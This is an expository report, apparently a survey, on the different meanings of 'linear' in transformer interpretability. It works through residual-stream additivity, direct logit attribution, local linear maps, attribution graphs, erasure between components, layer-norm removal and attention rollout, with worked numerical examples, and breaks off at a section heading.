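# The Linearity Assumption in Transformer Interpretability

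## Transformers, features and five meanings of "linear"

The transformer is the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network computes by examining its internal numbers. Many of its tools use linear algebra, which means they add vectors, project them onto directions or multiply them by fixed matrices. It is not obvious that these tools should work, since every layer of a transformer contains nonlinear operations. Researchers who use them often appeal to the "linear representation hypothesis", which says, roughly, that networks represent properties of their input as directions in a vector space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 papers from 2025 that use the phrase, against 11 from 2023, and found that a substantial share of the literature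 uses it mainly to justify linear methods.

These papers use the word "linear" with different meanings. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch counted at least three. This report distinguishes five, which require some notation to state precisely.

### Inside a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. An embedding matrix $W_E$ maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, adds a second learned vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector the network keeps for each token position and adds to at every layer. GPT-2 Small, the subject of *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), has 12 layers and a width $d$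 of 768. OpenAI's later open-weight models have a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Each layer has two sublayers, an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Let $x_i^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $L$ layers in all, and let $N$ be a normalisation step. For a token with embedding $e_i$ and position vector $p_i$:

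$$x_i^{0} = e_i + p_i$$

$$m_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(N(x_1^{\ell-1}), \ldots, N(x_i^{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(N(m_i^{\ell})\big)$$

$$\mathrm{logits}_i = W_U\,N(x_i^{L})$$

Here $m_i^{\ell}$ is the stream midway through the layer, and every $N$ has its own learned parameters. This arrangement is called "pre-norm" because $N$ acts on the copy of the stream that enters a sublayer and leaves the stream itself unchanged. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) omits $N$ from its version of the equations. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) includes it and explains that the network needs it because the stream's norm grows as more vectors are added.

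The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. Write $u_j$ for the normalised stream at position $j$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $W_Q u_j$, a key $W_K u_j$ and a value $W_V u_j$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is a score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted average of the value vectors, multiplied by an output matrix:

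$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V u_j$$

For example, two positions with scores of 0 and $\ln 3$ get weights of 1/4 and 3/4. The gpt-oss models add a learned term to the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one and a head can give every token a weight near zero.

The MLP works on each position separately. It computes $W_{\mathrm{out}}\,g(W_{\mathrm{in}}u)$, where $g$ is a nonlinear activation function that acts on each number individually. The simplest choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The intermediate values are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. gpt-oss-120b replaces each MLP with 128 smaller networks, called experts, and a linear map of the stream that scores the experts for each token.

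Normalisation comes in two common forms. Layer norm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. RMS norm, which Llama 2 and the gpt-oss models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalised stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

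Not every transformer follows these equations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes the main variants. BERT normalises the stream itself after each addition, while GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel from a single normalised input. GPT-J also handles position inside attention, so $p_i$ drops out. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger departure, in which the state $X$ holds several parallel streams and the update is $X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$. The learned matrix $A$ combines the streams into the layer's input, $B$ mixes the streams, and $C$ distributes the layer's output among them. Because $B$ is applied to the existing state at every layer, the state is no longer a plain running sum. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques implicitly assume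 a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models.

### Linear and affine maps

A map $f$ from vectors to vectors is linear if it satisfies additivity, $f(u+v) = f(u) + f(v)$ for all vectors $u$ and $v$, and scaling, $f(cu) = c\,f(u)$ for every vector $u$ and number $c$. In finite-dimensional spaces, the linear maps are exactly the multiplications by a fixed matrix.

The function $f(a, b) = (2a + b,\ 3b)$ is linear. For $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, -1)$, $f(u) + f(v) = (4, 6) + (5, -3) = (9, 3)$, which equals $f(u + v) = f(4, 1)$. Doubling $u$ also doubles the output, since $f(2, 4) = (8, 12) = 2f(u)$. ReLU does not preserve addition for the same two vectors. It leaves $u$ unchanged and turns $v$ into $(3, 0)$, so the outputs add up to $(4, 2)$, but applying it to $u + v$ gives $(4, 1)$. ReLU preserves scaling by positive factors but not by negative ones.

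An affine map is a linear map plus a fixed vector, such as $h(a, b) = (2a + b + 1,\ 3b)$. It is not additive, because $h(u) + h(v)$ includes the constant twice and $h(u+v)$ includes it once. The constant cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so differences between outputs still depend linearly on differences between inputs. Affine maps are routinely called "linear" in interpretability papers. Normalisation is neither linear nor affine. Doubling the input to RMS norm leaves the output unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

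### Features, directions and word vectors

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the sentiment of a review or the day of the week. Researchers have not agreed on a much more precise definition. Ferrando and colleagues use the term for properties that a human can interpret, while Lee and colleagues include any concept or relation that earlier work has tried to measure or manipulate inside a network. A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the $d$-dimensional space of the stream. The dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along $v$, and adding $\alpha v$ to $x$ moves it by $\alpha$ along $v$. Calling a feature a direction usually means that the dot product measures the feature, that adding $\alpha v$ changes it, or both.

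The idea is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors that a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, had learned from 320 million words of broadcast news. Starting from the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point very close to "queen". This means that $x_{\text{queen}} - x_{\text{king}} \approx x_{\text{woman}} - x_{\text{man}}$, so roughly the same offset takes a male word to its female counterpart, whichever pair it comes from. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed $x_b - x_a + x_c$ and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result (the smallest angle with it). On 8,000 grammatical questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", their best vectors were right 39.6% of the time, while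 guessing would be right a small fraction of one percent of the time.

A year later the method looked much stronger. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fitted 300-dimensional vectors to word co-occurrence counts from 42 billion tokens and reached 75.0% on the 19,544 questions of the Google analogy test. But a few relations make up much of that test, with countries and their capitals accounting for 57% of its semantic questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built the more balanced Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations and 99,200 questions. GloVe vectors that they trained scored 80.4% on the Google test but 28.5% on BATS. Accuracy also varied widely between relations. A second set of vectors, which they built directly from co-occurrence statistics, scored up to 79%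 on capitals and 0% on animals and their shelters (such as fox and den).

Even the successes depend partly on the scoring rule, which excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed that rule, and the nearest word was the third question word in 93% of cases. For plurals, picking the nearest neighbour of the third word, with no offset, was right 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time, because a plural tends to lie close to its singular. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) compares the offsets directly and finds that those of real BATS pairs agree with one another more than those of random sets do, though only weakly for semantic relations. So consistent offsets exist, but for far fewer relations than the king and queen example suggests.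 Gladkova and colleagues allow that when a relation scores low, the vectors may still contain it in a form that an offset cannot retrieve.

### Five claims

A word-vector table holds one fixed vector per word, whereas a transformer computes a new vector for each token at each layer, based on its context. Linearity can therefore hold or fail in more places in a transformer.

Additive writing is the claim that the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and all sublayer outputs so far:

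$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big(\mathrm{attn}_i^{k} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{k}\big)$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of small transformers on this sum. The terms are added together, but each may be a nonlinear function of the earlier ones. For example, in a one-number network with the update $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the output is an exact sum, but raising the input from 1 to 2 raises the output by 2, while raising it from −2 to −1 raises the output by 1.

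Under linear propagation, a change to the stream at one layer has approximately the same effect on a later layer whatever the starting point. If $F$ maps the stream at the first layer to the stream at the later one, the claim is that $F(x + \delta) \approx F(x) + T\delta$, with the same matrix $T$ for every input. For a very small change $\delta$, such a matrix exists wherever $F$ is smooth, but it is generally different at each $x$. A network can have linear propagation and still hold features that no linear readout recovers. Suppose the stream stores two bits as two coordinates and the later layers copy them unchanged. Propagation is then linear, but thresholding a weighted sum of the bits cannot determine whether exactly one of them is 1.

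A feature $y$ is linearly decodable if there are fixed weights $w$ and a constant $c$ such that, across inputs, $w \cdot x + c$ estimates $y$ well or, for a yes-or-no feature, falls on the correct side of a threshold. In the two-bit example, each bit is linearly decodable but "exactly one" is not. Linear decodability does not imply that the network uses the feature, so Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. For example, if the later weight matrices all map a direction to zero, a feature stored along it is still decodable, but adding more of that direction affects the output only through the normalisation factor.

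Linear intervention is the claim that replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ changes one feature by a predictable amount in every context. It concerns how the network responds to edits to its activations, and the network may never produce $v$ in its own activations. We also can't infer how a network stores the days of the week from a vector that reliably makes its text more cheerful.

The most ambitious claim, additive composition of features, describes the whole activation:

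$$x \approx b + \sum_k c_k v_k$$

Each $v_k$ is the direction of one feature, $c_k$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the linear representation hypothesis as this weighted sum of feature vectors. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all features and the weak version only some. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), reduces it to two properties, composition as addition and intensity as scaling, which correspond to the two tests for a linear map. Olah treats whether each feature has only one dimension as a separate question. Even if features compose by addition, they may not be cleanly decodable, because a network may use more feature directions than it has dimensions (superposition), and a readout of one feature then picks up traces of others.

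### Which tools rely on which claims

If one of these claims fails for a given model, layer and feature, there is less reason to use a tool that depends on it there. The tool's existing results remain valid as observations, as Lee and colleagues argue. The common tools do not all depend on the same claims.

| Tool | What it does | Claims it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | Multiplies attention weights across layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to a later position | Additive writing; linear propagation |
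| Logit lens | Applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer | Additive writing; linear decodability of the next token, with $W_U$ as the readout |
| Linear probe | Fits a weighted sum of coordinates that predicts a feature | Linear decodability |
| Steering vector | Adds a fixed vector to activations while the model runs | Linear intervention |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary | Additive composition of features; linear decodability, for the step that estimates each feature's strength |

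## What the architecture makes exactly linear

Of the five claims, only additive writing follows from the architecture alone. Substituting the attention equation for a layer into the MLP equation gives $x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attn}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{\ell}$. Repeating this substitution for $x_i^{\ell-1}$ and each layer below it shows that $x_i^{\ell}$ is the sum of the embedding and all the attention and MLP outputs up to layer $\ell$. The derivation relies only on the additions, so it holds however complicated the sublayers are.

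The attention terms split further into heads, and the MLP terms into neurons, each of which contributes its activation times one column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and counted 46,080 components. Each of the 12 layers has 3,072 neurons and 768 attention channels, where a channel is one coordinate of one head's value vector. The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the small vectors these components contribute.

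### Direct logit attribution

The sum becomes useful when we ask which components produced a prediction. In a model with RMS norm, the logit of token $t$ at the last layer is

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \frac{w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot x^{L})}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k (x^{L}_k)^2}$$

Here $w_t$ is the token's row of $W_U$, $\gamma$ holds the norm's learned factors, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If $x^L$ is a sum of components $c$, then

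$$\mathrm{logit}_t = \sum_c \frac{w_t \cdot (\gamma \odot c)}{\rho}$$

Each term is the direct logit attribution of one component, meaning that component's contribution to the token's score. Layer norm changes little, because subtracting the mean is linear and so applies to each component separately, and its learned constant adds a fixed amount to each logit.

The equation is exact for the run that produced $\rho$. But the attribution treats $\rho$ as a constant, which researchers call freezing the norm, when it depends on all the components together. A term can therefore differ from the effect of its component. For example, a stream of two coordinates might be the sum of $c_1 = (3, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0, 4)$, with learned factors of 1 and a token whose row of $W_U$ is $(1, 0)$. Then $\rho \approx 3.54$ and the logit is $3/3.54 \approx 0.85$, all of it attributed to $c_1$ and none to $c_2$. Without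 $c_2$, however, $\rho$ falls to 2.12 and the logit rises to 1.41, so $c_2$ was lowering the logit by 0.57, entirely through the norm.

### Linear reads, linear writes and paths

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a "deeply linear structure". They mean that the stream is a sum and that each sublayer reads from it and writes to it linearly. A sublayer starts by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and finishes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding that to the stream. Multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix therefore gives what they call virtual weights, which describe how much the later layer picks up of what the earlier one wrote. No coordinate of the stream is special either, because rotating the stream and every matrix that touches it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

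For small models without MLPs, they push the linearity back to the input tokens. Let $t_j$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out normalisation and position, a one-layer model computes

$$\mathrm{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, which can only capture which tokens tend to follow the current one. Each of the other terms is a path through one head, and consists of fixed matrices except for the attention weights $a^h_{ij}$, which depend on the tokens through a softmax. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run the model once to record the attention weights, then run it again with those weights fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

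This separates where a head attends from what it moves, and can explain odd behaviour. Suppose one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Once the head attends to "keep", its output depends only on "keep", so it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer models.

With more layers, the product of matrices expands into a sum over paths, where a path goes through one head or none at each layer. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. MLPs are a more basic obstacle, because their activation function remains even when the attention weights are fixed. Only the neurons of the last MLP have a simple linear effect on the logits, again with the norm frozen. Elhage and colleagues handle the norms inside the network by folding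 everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices and treating the scale as a variable weight on each path. This makes paths through different norms hard to compare.

### Hewitt's objection

The computer scientist John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, objects to using the residual stream's linear structure to justify interpretability tools. He asks what the stream is linear with respect to. If the outputs of all sublayers so far are the columns of a matrix $H$, the stream is $H\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Hewitt accepts that the stream is exactly linear in the sublayer outputs.

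Steering adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$. This changes the input to every later sublayer, so all the later columns of $H$ change in ways that depend on the nonlinearities of the MLPs, the norms and attention. The stream at a later layer therefore does not, in general, become $H\mathbf{1} + v$, or even $H\mathbf{1} + f(v)$ for some simple function $f$.

A stream with two coordinates and an MLP with one neuron are enough to show this. The neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and adds the result to the second coordinate, with no normalisation. We start at $x = (1, 2)$ and add multiples of $v = (1, 0)$.

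| Stream before the MLP | MLP output | Stream after the MLP | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = (1, 2)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 2)$ | |
| $x + v = (2, 2)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(2, 2)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $x + 2v = (3, 2)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(3, 3)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| $x + 3v = (4, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(4, 4)$ | $(3, 2)$ |

Additive writing holds in every row, but adding $2v$ does not change the result by $(2, 0)$, which is twice the effect of adding $v$. The effect also depends on the starting point. Adding $v$ changes the result by $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 2)$ and by $(1, 1)$ at $(3, 2)$.

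Hewitt's second argument is that a network's state is a weighted sum of layer outputs even without residual connections. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer replaces the previous state instead of adding to it. The current state is still a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with weight 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. So if such a sum were enough to make a transformer deeply linear, every neural network would be deeply linear too.

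He also rejects the language of linear reads and writes. An MLP begins with a matrix multiplication, but so do very complicated functions, and the matrix restricts what the MLP can respond to only if it maps some directions to zero. His objection to linear writes is weaker because it assumes that a norm acts on the MLP's output before it is added to the stream, which would make the write nonlinear even in the neuron activations. In the pre-norm design, the norm acts on the MLP's input, so the write is exactly linear in those activations, although the activations are still nonlinear functions of the stream.

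Hewitt is right that the sum guarantees nothing about edits. But comparing a transformer with a plain feed-forward network shows what residual connections add. In the plain network, the sum assigns the whole state to the last layer, which is uninformative. In a transformer, every write has weight 1, and only one norm and one matrix separate the final stream from the logits, so the sum is an informative account of what each component contributed to the output in a completed run. Using it to predict a different run also requires assuming linear propagation.

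Hewitt concedes that additive edits often work, at least approximately, and for interesting high-level concepts. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for gradient descent to find functions that use the additive flow of information. He regards the success of these edits as an empirical result about trained networks, and thinks tools such as steering vectors and the logit lens should be trusted only as far as their results justify.

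### A different matrix for every input

A transformer is also linear in another sense, which covers the MLPs too. In the example above, the ReLU multiplies its input by a gate that is either 0 or 1. At $(3, 2)$ the gate is 1 and the whole computation is the map $(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1, x_1)$, while at $(1, 2)$ the gate is 0 and the computation is the identity map. If we hold the gate at its current value, the network just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix.

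Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this idea to open-weight models from several families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Many of these models have no additive constants in their layers, which helps, since a constant would make the map affine. Golden held three things at the values they take on a given prompt: the scale in every norm, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in every activation function. The model's final output vector $y$ is then a sum over the input embeddings, with one matrix for each token:

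$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i$$

This reproduced the output with a relative error of about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and about one part in a thousand in 16-bit. A few directions dominated the matrices. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading output directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "Golden" and "most".

The accuracy of $J$ is not evidence of linearity, because for any nonzero input and any output, some matrix maps one to the other. These matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights, but they do not predict what happens when the input changes. For example, the Swish activation is $x$ times $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. With the sigmoid frozen, the prediction for $x = 3$ is 2.642, but the true value is 2.858. The ordinary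 derivative at 2 also accounts for the change in the sigmoid and gives a better prediction, 2.852. However, multiplying that derivative by the input at $x = 2$ gives 2.182 instead of the true output, 1.762.

Golden acknowledges that the matrices hold only at the input where they were computed and become very different a short distance away. He replies that real inputs consist of tokens, so the model never receives an embedding that is merely near a real one. That argument is reasonable for describing a prediction on a given prompt, but it doesn't cover edits to the activations, because an edit moves the model to such a nearby point.

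### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the same freezing to build a step-by-step account of a prediction, but replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder is trained to approximate the MLP outputs with a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at any position. Each feature takes its input from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

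For a given prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and the norm scales at the values from the original model, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. The corrected replacement matches the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt. The input to feature $t$, before its activation threshold, is a plain sum over earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

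Here $a_s$ is the activation of node $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ sums over all linear paths from $s$ to $t$ through residual connections and frozen attention heads. An attribution graph shows the nodes and these contributions. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group".

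Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but doesn't show how the model located that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph also traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but omits the step where the model identifies 1945 as correct. Error terms leave another gap because they feed into later nodes but have no inputs of their own. On a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so it was impossible to trace where the model's refusal came from.

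The graphs also describe a run better than they predict the effect of an edit. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the frozen replacement and to the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect the missing norm scales are the reason.

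A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the question of why heads attend where they do. An attention score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query position's stream when the key position's stream is fixed, and vice versa. So if each stream is a sum of feature directions, $\sum_k c_k v_k$ at the query position and $\sum_m c'_m v_m$ at the key position, the score (up to a constant factor) is a sum over pairs of features:

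$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_{k,m} c_k\, c'_m\; v_k^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, v_m$$

This expansion requires features to combine additively, as well as additive writing. Kamath and colleagues obtained the features from sparse autoencoders and kept the remainder as a separate error term. In the "Aunt Sally" example, features on the word "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle contributed substantially to the relevant heads' scores. When the researchers removed those features from the heads' key inputs, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B.

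The expansion applies to the scores before the softmax. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a full explanation also has to cover why the other positions scored lower. Kamath and colleagues still had to look for those effects by hand. Their switch from transcoders to sparse autoencoders also made attributions through the MLPs nonlinear. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that doesn't need a replacement model. It uses a single run to identify low-dimensional signals in the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

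### Writes that later layers erase

A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later component removes it. Elhage and colleagues noticed hints that some components remove earlier outputs by reading a direction and writing its negative. They called this "memory management" and suggested that it frees space, since the stream has far fewer dimensions than the neurons and heads that use it have in total.

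*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of erasure in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and a 512-dimensional stream. The paper measures how much of a component's output $b$ is present in the stream $a$ by computing $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$. For one head in layer 0, this ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output and stayed near 1 through layer 1. After the attention block of layer 2, it was 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads were writing in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 90% of the early head's output. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what those six heads read as their values, and changed nothing else, the ratio after layer 2 attention was 0.91. Most of the erasure was therefore a response to the early head's own write.

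The sum remains correct under erasure because it includes both the write and its removal, with opposite signs. Looking at only one of these terms can be misleading. Across sampled text, the early head's attribution had a correlation of −0.70 with the attribution of the part of the later heads' output that responds to it. Janiak and colleagues also constructed four prompts on which the early head appears to matter. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Attribution assigns the early head a substantial share of the preference for "bottom" over "top". But when they fed that head unrelated text instead, its attribution hardly changed, so the head cannot have been using the prompt to choose the word. The same test strongly changed the attributions of four other heads.

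Cancellation between attributions extends well beyond that one head in one small model. Oskin compared the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The opposing contributions added up to a median of seven times the net total. This does not show that components are erasing one another, since unrelated writes can also have opposite signs, but it makes any count of "important" components depend heavily on how contributions are totaled. In Oskin's GPT-2-sized model, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net contribution to a typical prediction, while 23,971 were needed to reach 90% of the total with signs ignored.

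Removing the top components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their attributions, because the remaining components partly compensated. Removal also shrinks the stream, which changes the final norm's scale, as in the earlier two-component example. In the original GPT-2, this effect was strong enough that removing components with positive attributions could appear to raise the logit. Oskin therefore measures the margin between the predicted token's logit and that of its closest competitor. Shifting all logits equally leaves this margin unchanged, and a common rescaling cannot change its sign.

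### Attribution without layer norm

To test how much freezing the norm distorts attribution in practice, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the norms from all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in each norm with a fixed average, which turns the norm into an affine map. Doing this everywhere at once destroyed the model, so they replaced one norm at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. The smallest model needed 300 training steps in total. On a filtered set of web text, the prediction loss of the resulting models was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with norms. The largest model failed badly on a few unusual sequences outside that set.

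A head's direct effect is the change in the logit when the head's output is subtracted from the final stream and the norm is recomputed. In GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences, the average gap between this effect and the head's direct logit attribution was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. After additional training with the norms left in place, the gap was 58%. Without the norms it was zero, because the map from the final stream to the logits is then affine, and subtracting a component from the input of an affine map removes exactly that component's term. The 49% gap means that attribution in the ordinary model is a rough guide to a head's effect on the logit, even when only the final step is considered.

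Some neurons work mainly through the distortion. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but change all logits by nearly the same amount. An equal change to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities, so these neurons would appear to do nothing under attribution. But like $c_2$ in the earlier example, they change the norm's scale, which makes all the differences between logits larger or smaller. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the top three confidence neurons with their averages, the loss changed noticeably in the original model but not at all in the model without norms. The model without norms was also overconfident, perhaps partly because these neurons had stopped working.

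Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if an activation from one prompt replaced the corresponding activation in another. Researchers had blamed layer norm for many of its errors. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts and found that removing layer norm did not make the estimates more accurate. They concluded that the errors probably come from the transformer's other nonlinearities.

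## Attention rollout and what it leaves out

Attention rollout estimates how much each input token contributes to a later position by multiplying attention weights across layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced it because attention weights are hard to interpret above the first layer. A head in layer 5 may attend strongly to position 3, but by then the vector at position 3 also contains information from other tokens. Rollout traces the weights back to the input. It needs only the attention weights from a single run. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers.

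### The calculation

Let $A^{\ell}$ be the attention weights of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads. Row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to each position. To account for the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema treat a layer as the update $V + AV = (I + A)V$, where $V$ has one row per position and $I$ is the identity matrix. They halve $I + A$ so that each row still sums to one, and then multiply the layers together:

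$$\hat A^{\ell} = \tfrac12 A^{\ell} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the estimated influence of token $j$ on position $i$.

Take three tokens and two layers, with negligible weights rounded to zero. In layer 1, two heads at position 3 have weights $(0, 0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0, 0.1, 0.9)$, which average to $(0, 0.4, 0.6)$. Suppose the averaged matrices are

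$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.8&0.2&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0&0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Mixing each with the identity and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0&0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.52&0.48&0\\0.16&0.36&0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

Position 3 never attends to token 1, but the last row still gives token 1 an influence of 0.16. This influence comes through position 2, which attends to token 1 in layer 1 (weight 0.4). Position 3 then attends to position 2 in layer 2 (weight 0.4), and multiplying the two weights gives 0.16.

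### What the product assumes

In a network with one head per layer, no norms or MLPs, and frozen attention weights, token 1 contributes exactly $0.64\,M_2 M_1 x_1$ to the final vector at position 3. Here $M_\ell = W_O W_V$ is the combined matrix for layer $\ell$, and 0.64 is the product of two attention weights of 0.8. If both matrices were the identity, the whole vector would be $0.64x_1 + 1.44x_2 + 1.92x_3$, and dividing the coefficients by four would give the last row of $R$. So rollout is exact for such a network when its attention blocks copy vectors between positions without changing them. Applying it to a real transformer requires several assumptions.

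| What rollout assumes | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| The residual and attention branches contribute equally | Possible in principle, but measurements contradict it |
| Value and output matrices copy vectors unchanged | False by construction for a single head, which is narrower than the stream |
| Averaging the heads loses nothing | Not when heads differ in both their weights and their matrices |
| Norms scale all positions alike | Not in general, because each vector gets its own scale factor |
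| MLPs leave the stream unchanged | False by construction, because they transform the vector at each position |
| Changing a token leaves the attention weights unchanged | False by construction, because queries and keys depend on the tokens |

The second and third assumptions also conflict. In BERT-base, each head has 64 dimensions and the stream has 768, so no single head can copy the whole stream. The 12 heads of a layer could copy it together, 64 dimensions each, but only if they all had the same attention weights.

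Rollout scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that a token counted against a prediction. When one head erases what another wrote, as in GELU-4L, rollout counts the erasing head's attention as additional influence.

### Tests against deletion and gradients

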